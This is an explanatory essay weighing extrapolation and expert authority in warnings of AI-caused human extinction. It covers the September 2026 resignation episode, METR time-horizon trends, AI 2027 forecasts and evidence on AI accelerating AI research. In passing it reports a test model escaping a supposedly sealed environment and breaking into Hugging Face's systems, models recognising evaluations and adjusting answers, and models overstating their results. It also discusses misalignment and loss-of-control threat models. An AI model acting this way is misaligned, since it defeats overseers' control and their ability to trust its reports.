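# Extrapolation and Expert Authority in Warnings of Human Extinction from AI

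## The extinction warnings and the two objections to them

For more than a decade, scientists, philosophers and technology executives have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Critics answer that the warning relies on two weak forms of argument, extrapolation and the appeal to authority. Extrapolation is inferring that an observed pattern continues beyond the observed range, and an appeal to authority supports a claim by pointing to who holds it. Risk advocates, the people who argue publicly that extinction from AI is likely enough to demand action now, reply that they also have arguments about how such systems would behave, that trends are ordinary evidence, and that laypeople have good reason to listen to those who know the field. Several of the best-known critics do not think AI is safe.

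### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

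Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He called the risk from current models low.

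Then a much more famous person, Geoffrey Hinton, backed the figure on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September. Hinton is a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. He told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same answer, which NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports more fully than most, he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, because people have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. He was firm only that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent.

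The press soon merged the two claims. Coxon had given a date but no probability, while Hubinger had given a 10 per cent probability and a later date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. In the same newspaper, O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) attributed the 10 per cent to Coxon, although other reports attribute it to Hubinger. Both articles presented a considerably more frightening forecast than Hubinger's.

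Politicians and executives disagreed about the warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September asking the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed slowing down, and AI shares fell worldwide the following Monday. That day President Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone on stage at a conference. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, as reported in Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Huang called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argued that the year's reports of AI's destructive power justified fear and aggressive regulation.

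### Earlier warnings, 2014 to 2026

Little of this was new, as the science writer Philip Ball (2026) pointed out that October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* magazine. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the autumn of that year, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both men signed an open letter in January 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks. The signatories asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and they did not mention extinction.

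In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the same institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Musk signed again, along with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but no major laboratory paused its training.

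On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so people who thought extinction remote and people who thought it nearly certain could both sign.

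Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among those who consider extinction nearly certain, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies did not. The preamble's list of concerns began with economic obsolescence and ended with extinction. In July 2026, more than a thousand technology workers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

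Over these years the demands grew stronger, from research to a pause to a ban. The signatories continued to give little reasoning in the statements themselves, so anyone who read only the statements had little besides the names to judge the warning by.

### The warning in four steps

There is an argument behind the names, and both objections are easier to judge once it is laid out:

1. The abilities of AI systems are rising.
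2. They will pass human abilities.
3. Systems that capable could escape human control and kill everyone.
4. People who know the field say so.

That abilities are rising is an observation. Critics argue over what the measurements measure, but few of them deny the rise.

The claim that AI will surpass human abilities is an extrapolation from its progress so far. In remarks quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon said that the models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", that everyone has watched the progress so far, and that "progress is not slowing". The blogger Scott Alexander gives the simplest version of the argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series passes human intelligence. He says the argument needs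 to be no more philosophical than that. At the far end of the series is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Newspapers often use the word for anything smarter than a person, which is a much lower standard.

The claim about escape and killing rests mostly on a proposed mechanism, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a stationery company instructs a superintelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible, and the system, without malice, converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the means of making them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that something like this is the most likely result of rushing ahead. Their If Anyone Builds It piece *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes an AI that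 consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity. Hinton, on *Newsnight*, spoke of systems that could design biological viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or cause chaos merely by talking to people. None of this relies on extrapolating a trend. But risk advocates do extrapolate when they present a real incident as a small sample of the catastrophe, as Coxon did when CNN asked him how extinction might happen.

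The appeal to people who know the field is an appeal to authority. It gives people who cannot check the other claims a reason to accept them, though the experts' warnings do not themselves affect how dangerous AI is. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, made this appeal bluntly on *Newsnight*, saying that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are giving the warning. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising capable AI systems, made it more subtly. He said that more senior people in the field usually express greater worry, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), a Czech report on the resignation.

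Marks also wrote of "human extinction" or "similarly bad" outcomes, which covers more than extinction. Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk also includes permanent collapse or permanent loss of human control. If machines permanently ruled over eight billion living people, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Evidence that people may lose control of AI therefore bears directly on existential risk, but it bears on extinction only with a further argument that whatever takes control would go on to kill everyone.

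### The objection to extrapolation

A trend supports a forecast as long as whatever produced the trend keeps operating, which researchers can check within the observed range. The warning depends on two extrapolations beyond that range, one from improving models to models that surpass people at nearly everything, and the other from models that misbehave in tests to human extinction. Nobody has observed either outcome, as Hinton concedes when he says that people have never created anything smarter than themselves.

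The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the premise of the first of these leaps. In a passage Alexander quotes, he complains that risk advocates treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extend from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and then to something all-knowing. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. If he is right, there may be no single scale of intelligence to extend. Alexander answers that people had no trouble calling each model more intelligent than the last, and that since about 2019 Pinker has kept doubting that the next improvement would come.

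Ball gives a cultural explanation for the same leap. He thinks the industry has presented technical advance as close to a law of nature, so the public hears "it will continue" as a fact about the world when it is partly a decision by companies to continue. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar argument in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). She argues that those who promise utopia and those who predict doom tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent, and that journalists leave readers to choose only whether the machines will be good or bad.

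The critics' best evidence against the leap from misbehaviour to extinction is the incident Coxon chose. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says he could have made up Coxon's story himself, with no inside knowledge. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reads the incident as evidence of poor security. She pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, that the engineers had inadvertently left a route to the internet, and that they could have shut the model down at any time had they been paying attention.

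It is that, but it is also evidence that a model will exploit an opening even when its instructions forbid it, and "had they been paying attention" is a demanding condition. Still, the critics are right that a break-in at a data platform is no evidence about whether an AI could or would kill everyone.

### The objection to authority

Ball makes the point most sharply by quoting Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She objects that when someone who works at an AI company says that AI may end humanity, reporters present the job as the qualification for the claim, which is then repeated with the job title attached. Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation started the affair, and dismaying that so few people asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. He writes that people generally assumed that those making the technology surely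 know best.

In its strongest form, the objection concerns both subject matter and evidence. An AI researcher who knows how to train a language model may know no more than a well-read accountant about whether an engineered virus could reach every human settlement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine the extinction event beginning.

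An insider's testimony is most valuable when he has seen something that outsiders have not. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not personally witnessed Anthropic compromising on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. In his most famous sentence, he describes what his colleagues believe. He is a good witness to that, but his testimony does not establish whether they are right. Ball also complains that no one seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

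Ball applies the rule to optimistic forecasts about AI as well as to warnings, which makes it harder to dismiss as a debating trick. Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both have Nobel prizes. Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that, Ball says, cognitive scientists despair of. Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so gets a similar reception from drug developers. A reader who discounts that forecast because medicine is not Hassabis's field has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to Hinton's warnings of extinction.

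The objection goes too far when the standfirst to Ball's September essay says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Whatever one thinks of their commercial motives, that cannot be true in every case. Coxon also reported that models now recognise when they are being evaluated and take it into account in their answers. He dealt with this routinely at work, so he is better placed to discuss it than nearly any of his critics. And most people cannot assess the most advanced models themselves, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* observes, so they must trust somebody. The article concludes that this gives experts a particular responsibility when they talk about catastrophe.

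### Weak argument, small risk, no action

If both objections succeed completely, they show that the argument, as its advocates usually give it in public, does not establish its conclusion. The claims that the risk is small and that nobody needs to do anything about it each need a separate argument, although people on both sides regularly take them to follow from the objections.

Refuting the reasons for a high estimate of extinction risk does not supply reasons for a low one. The Irish Times quotes Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, as saying that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". If she is right, confident reassurance is as unjustified as confident alarm. Véliz suspects that the lower forecasts are closer to the truth, but cluelessness cannot justify that further judgement. Hinton starts from much the same ignorance and considers an estimate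 of 10 per cent reasonable.

Whether to act is a separate question, because it depends on the action's drawbacks and what else it would achieve. Ball thinks the extinction scenarios are fantasies but wants urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He and the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe fear that talk of extinction makes a convenient smokescreen for these harms. Marcus believes that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses the difference between AI safety and AI doom, which disappears if rejecting doom means neglecting safety. Trump, by contrast, dismissed both in one day, saying that the warnings were a hoax, the robots would not be taking over, and the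 only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Risk advocates can make the same jump in reverse. Homeland Security News Wire warns that almost any sacrifice starts to look tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Someone who goes straight from "this could kill everyone" to "stop it whatever the consequences" has left out how likely extinction is and whether trying to stop it would work.

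## Extending capability trends into the future

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human abilities usually start from one graph. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models, plots the length of task each new model can complete, which has risen steeply since 2019. If the trend continues for a few more years, AI models will be able to do months of skilled work unaided. Whether to believe this forecast depends on how METR measures each model and what has caused the increase.

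### From a set of tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longer tasks, described in emptysqua.re's review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results.

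METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timings. Like a new hire or a freelancer, these people start each task without knowing the project, so someone who already knew it would often finish much sooner.

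Each model attempts each task six times. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b sets how steeply success falls away. When t equals H, p is exactly one half. H is therefore the model's 50 per cent time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time.

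The name misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than humans. The 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

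The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, and draw a line through the points. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, AI would automate many tasks that take a person a month within five years. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 196 days, but METR (2026) now put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days.

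*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave the latest figures on 20 November 2026, after METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes.

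### What the doubling time does to a forecast

If H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

If a model starts with a time horizon of 8 hours, a doubling time of 4 months gives six doublings in two years and a horizon of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 3.4 doublings and a horizon of 86 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. Both doubling times come from METR's data, and they differ mainly because the trend lines are fitted to different years.

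| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 26 hours | 86 hours | 283 hours |
| 4 months | 64 hours | 512 hours | 4,096 hours |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 84 hours | about 3,300 hours | about 30 million hours |

An error in the starting point matters less, because doubling H0 brings every milestone forward by only one doubling time. The uncertainty is still large. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months at the faster rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could help find its upper limit.

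The error from a wrong doubling time grows the further ahead the trend is projected. Over six months, the two rates multiply the horizon by 2.8 and 1.8; over five years, they multiply it by about 33,000 and 380. When METR assessed the risks from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected the trend only six months forward, to put an upper bound on what the company might soon build. This is a much safer use of the trend than predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

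The bottom row of the table shows growth that is faster than exponential. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to a finite total, ten times the first. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* included a curve of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI automates first coding and then AI research, and in one of the endings AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

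Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal made a more useful criticism, objecting that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on nearly the same date whatever ability the models start with, and that its authors had given little reason for choosing it. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some corrections and defended the general shape. He argued that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and any curve that gets there must bend upward at some point. That is a fair argument for a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend happens or justify the 10 per cent.

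Commenters on the forum LessWrong checked the accelerating curve against new models. One noted in the thread tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of that year. The critics were right about 2025, which ended with Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80 per cent early in 2026. The curve was off by months, a much smaller error than its critics expected, though one model near the curve does not show that the curve is correct.

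In August 2026 the forecasters themselves wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth should be. The forecasters added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

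### Software tests and real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can mark them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a record on such tasks does not measure general intelligence, and that 50 per cent success is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. His second point is supported by how sharply the horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its 80 per cent horizon is then about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. The measured drop for Opus 4.5 was larger, from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent to 27 minutes at 80 per cent, less than a tenth as long.

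METR answers that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, agents will still reach the higher reliability, but later. With horizons doubling every four months, a tenfold gap means a delay of a little over a year. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting levels. It acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents did worse on the messier ones.

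In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks that METR has been less open about the humans it timed, whom he considers too few and too much like METR's own staff. Fox mentions in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's authors has replied that the central findings survive the methodological criticism. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a subtler fault when they re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks hardly get more difficult for an AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the fast progress on the graph came from models moving through this easier range, which they have now passed. Outside it, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of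 human time, as METR assumed.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. On a thermometer, one degree always means the same amount of warming, but benchmarks can usually show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. On this view, nobody is entitled to say that intelligence is growing exponentially or that it is stalling.

One way around the problem is to measure how AI performs in real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague or impossible requests. Projections from benchmark scores gave task lengths more than thirty times greater.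 Naam admits that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. More seriously, he finds that OpenAI's in-house figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

METR's November update and a test by the research group Epoch AI support him. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

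But progress in 2026 showed that such failures are not necessarily fixed limits. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. Humans could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. The Remote Labor Index is a more direct response to the complaint about artificial tasks, because it uses paid freelance projects and measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

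Models still fail to complete more than half the projects. Over the year, though, they have often begun to succeed at open-ended work they had previously failed at, and sceptics have been no better at predicting where this progress will end than extrapolations of METR's trend line.

### Limits of chips, power, data and ideas

A trend can also end because something it needs runs out. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that AI depends on processors, electricity and cooling. He cites a 2025 International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, an increase by a factor of 2.3. A time horizon that doubled every four months would grow by a factor of 262,144 over the same six years. More electricity alone cannot sustain such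 a trend, so most of the growth would have to come from better chips and better methods. Davila Montenegro accepts that it might, since improved algorithms get more from the same equipment.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had mostly not required larger training runs. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. They concluded that further improvement was more likely than a plateau.

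Reinforcement learning also has limits. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which fits the weak results on judgement. Its share of the companies' computing budgets started small and has grown quickly, but it cannot exceed 100%. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted on these grounds that growth in time horizons would fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It had not done so by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, almost exactly a tenfold increase each year. The prediction also covers 2027, and its reasoning is sound.

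David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most careful case against the further idea that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this requires fast growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, but good ideas usually get harder to find as research proceeds. To keep doubling the density of computer chips, the industry came to need more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process also tends to move at the speed of its slowest part, so an AI that writes code instantly may still have to wait weeks for an experiment. Chips face physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear increases in performance.

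The hypothesis depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI improves itself by 10 points, the improved version can add only 5, the next 2.5, and so on. However many rounds follow, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each round instead adds at least as much as the last, the total gain has no ceiling. Thorstad examines two well-known defences of the hypothesis, by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, and finds that neither gives enough reason to expect gains to keep up in this way for long. Since the claim is extraordinary, he puts the burden of proof on those who make it.

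Risk advocates can partly answer Thorstad with his own example of chip density, which kept doubling for decades because industry kept adding researchers. A company with AI researchers could add them far faster than any university can train people. But adding researchers does not shorten an experiment, so this reply leaves Thorstad's bottlenecks in place. A greater limitation of his argument is that it only denies that AI will rapidly improve itself to many times human intelligence. AI could pass the best human researchers, or become hard to control, well before diminishing returns set in.

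### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Thorstad wrote when self-improvement was mostly a thought experiment. There is now some evidence, and it conflicts.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an internal index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI, mostly through staff using models as assistants.

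METR acknowledges most of the estimate's weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic also removed much of the key evidence from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means that outsiders cannot settle an important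 disagreement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

OpenAI's figures show that its agents are improving but still fail often. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that same month, the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeds at about 50 per cent of tasks that are a working week long, so the agents inside OpenAI had a similar success rate on much shorter tasks.

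Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the interview is weaker evidence than the measured index.

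Company pride is less likely to bias controlled tests. In October Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. METR had earlier tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Humans spend about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain in speed, while the best two models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent on budgets of up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

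Models do better when a person directs them. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, which had a clear target, and it compared Fable 5 with an older model rather than with no AI. Together with the other tests, it suggests that AI is already very useful for well-specified research but poor at inventing new methods. That usefulness alone could give a company a real acceleration, but it is doubtful that the acceleration would keep increasing unless AI could also invent new methods.

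### Why the AI Futures Project shortened its dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier since *AI 2027*. In January 2026, the team put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported, citing The Guardian. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of faster growth in time horizons.

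The group then shortened its dates sharply, five days after METR's report on Anthropic came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the report the biggest single influence on them. They focus on the acceleration that comes from AI, which is 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. The acceleration was also about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

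All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the best in the world and use no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group supports the new dates with several extrapolations. A straight line through recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the group allows for uncertainty in the line's parameters. Anthropic's record of how many tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and the productivity gains its staff report give mid-2028. Among runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date is February 2027.

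This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share evidence. Most depend on about a year of data from one company, and some use staff estimates of their own productivity, which METR considered very weak evidence. The blogger Zvi found the report unsurprising and alarming, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could slow progress. The report's authors had not established why their earlier model failed. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but a model that has just missed by so much is a doubtful guide to the next month, let alone 2028.

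None of these dates is a forecast of extinction. Davila Montenegro points out that using a benchmark trend to predict when a catastrophe will happen requires a causal model, which no benchmark contains.

### Expecting a stall is also a forecast

Risk advocates have a good reply to critics who dismiss extrapolation as line-drawing. Predicting that progress will soon level off also goes beyond the data, and fewer data points support it. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve to the time horizons but decided against it because it had seen no sign of slowing. Such a curve looks exponential at first, so small changes in the early data points can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Some exponential trends also last a long time. The doubling of components on a chip that Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s continued for more than fifty years, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an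 AI boom?* recalls, despite many forecasts of its end.

Cautious forecasts of AI capabilities have done poorly lately. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, models had reached about a working week, close to that upper figure. The forecast was too low even though the forecaster had already raised it above the long-run trend.

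Past growth alone does not show whether growth will continue or stall. Someone who expects it to continue should be able to name what drives it and show that those drivers will last through the forecast period. The obvious candidates are spending on computing, the spread of reinforcement learning, and AI's help with research. The most useful new evidence would be a steady rise in the length of real research tasks that models complete inside AI companies, at roughly the pace of METR's trend line. Someone who expects a stall should be able to point to an input that is running out with no substitute in sight, several successive models that fall below the trend, or returns to research that fall faster than AI adds research effort.

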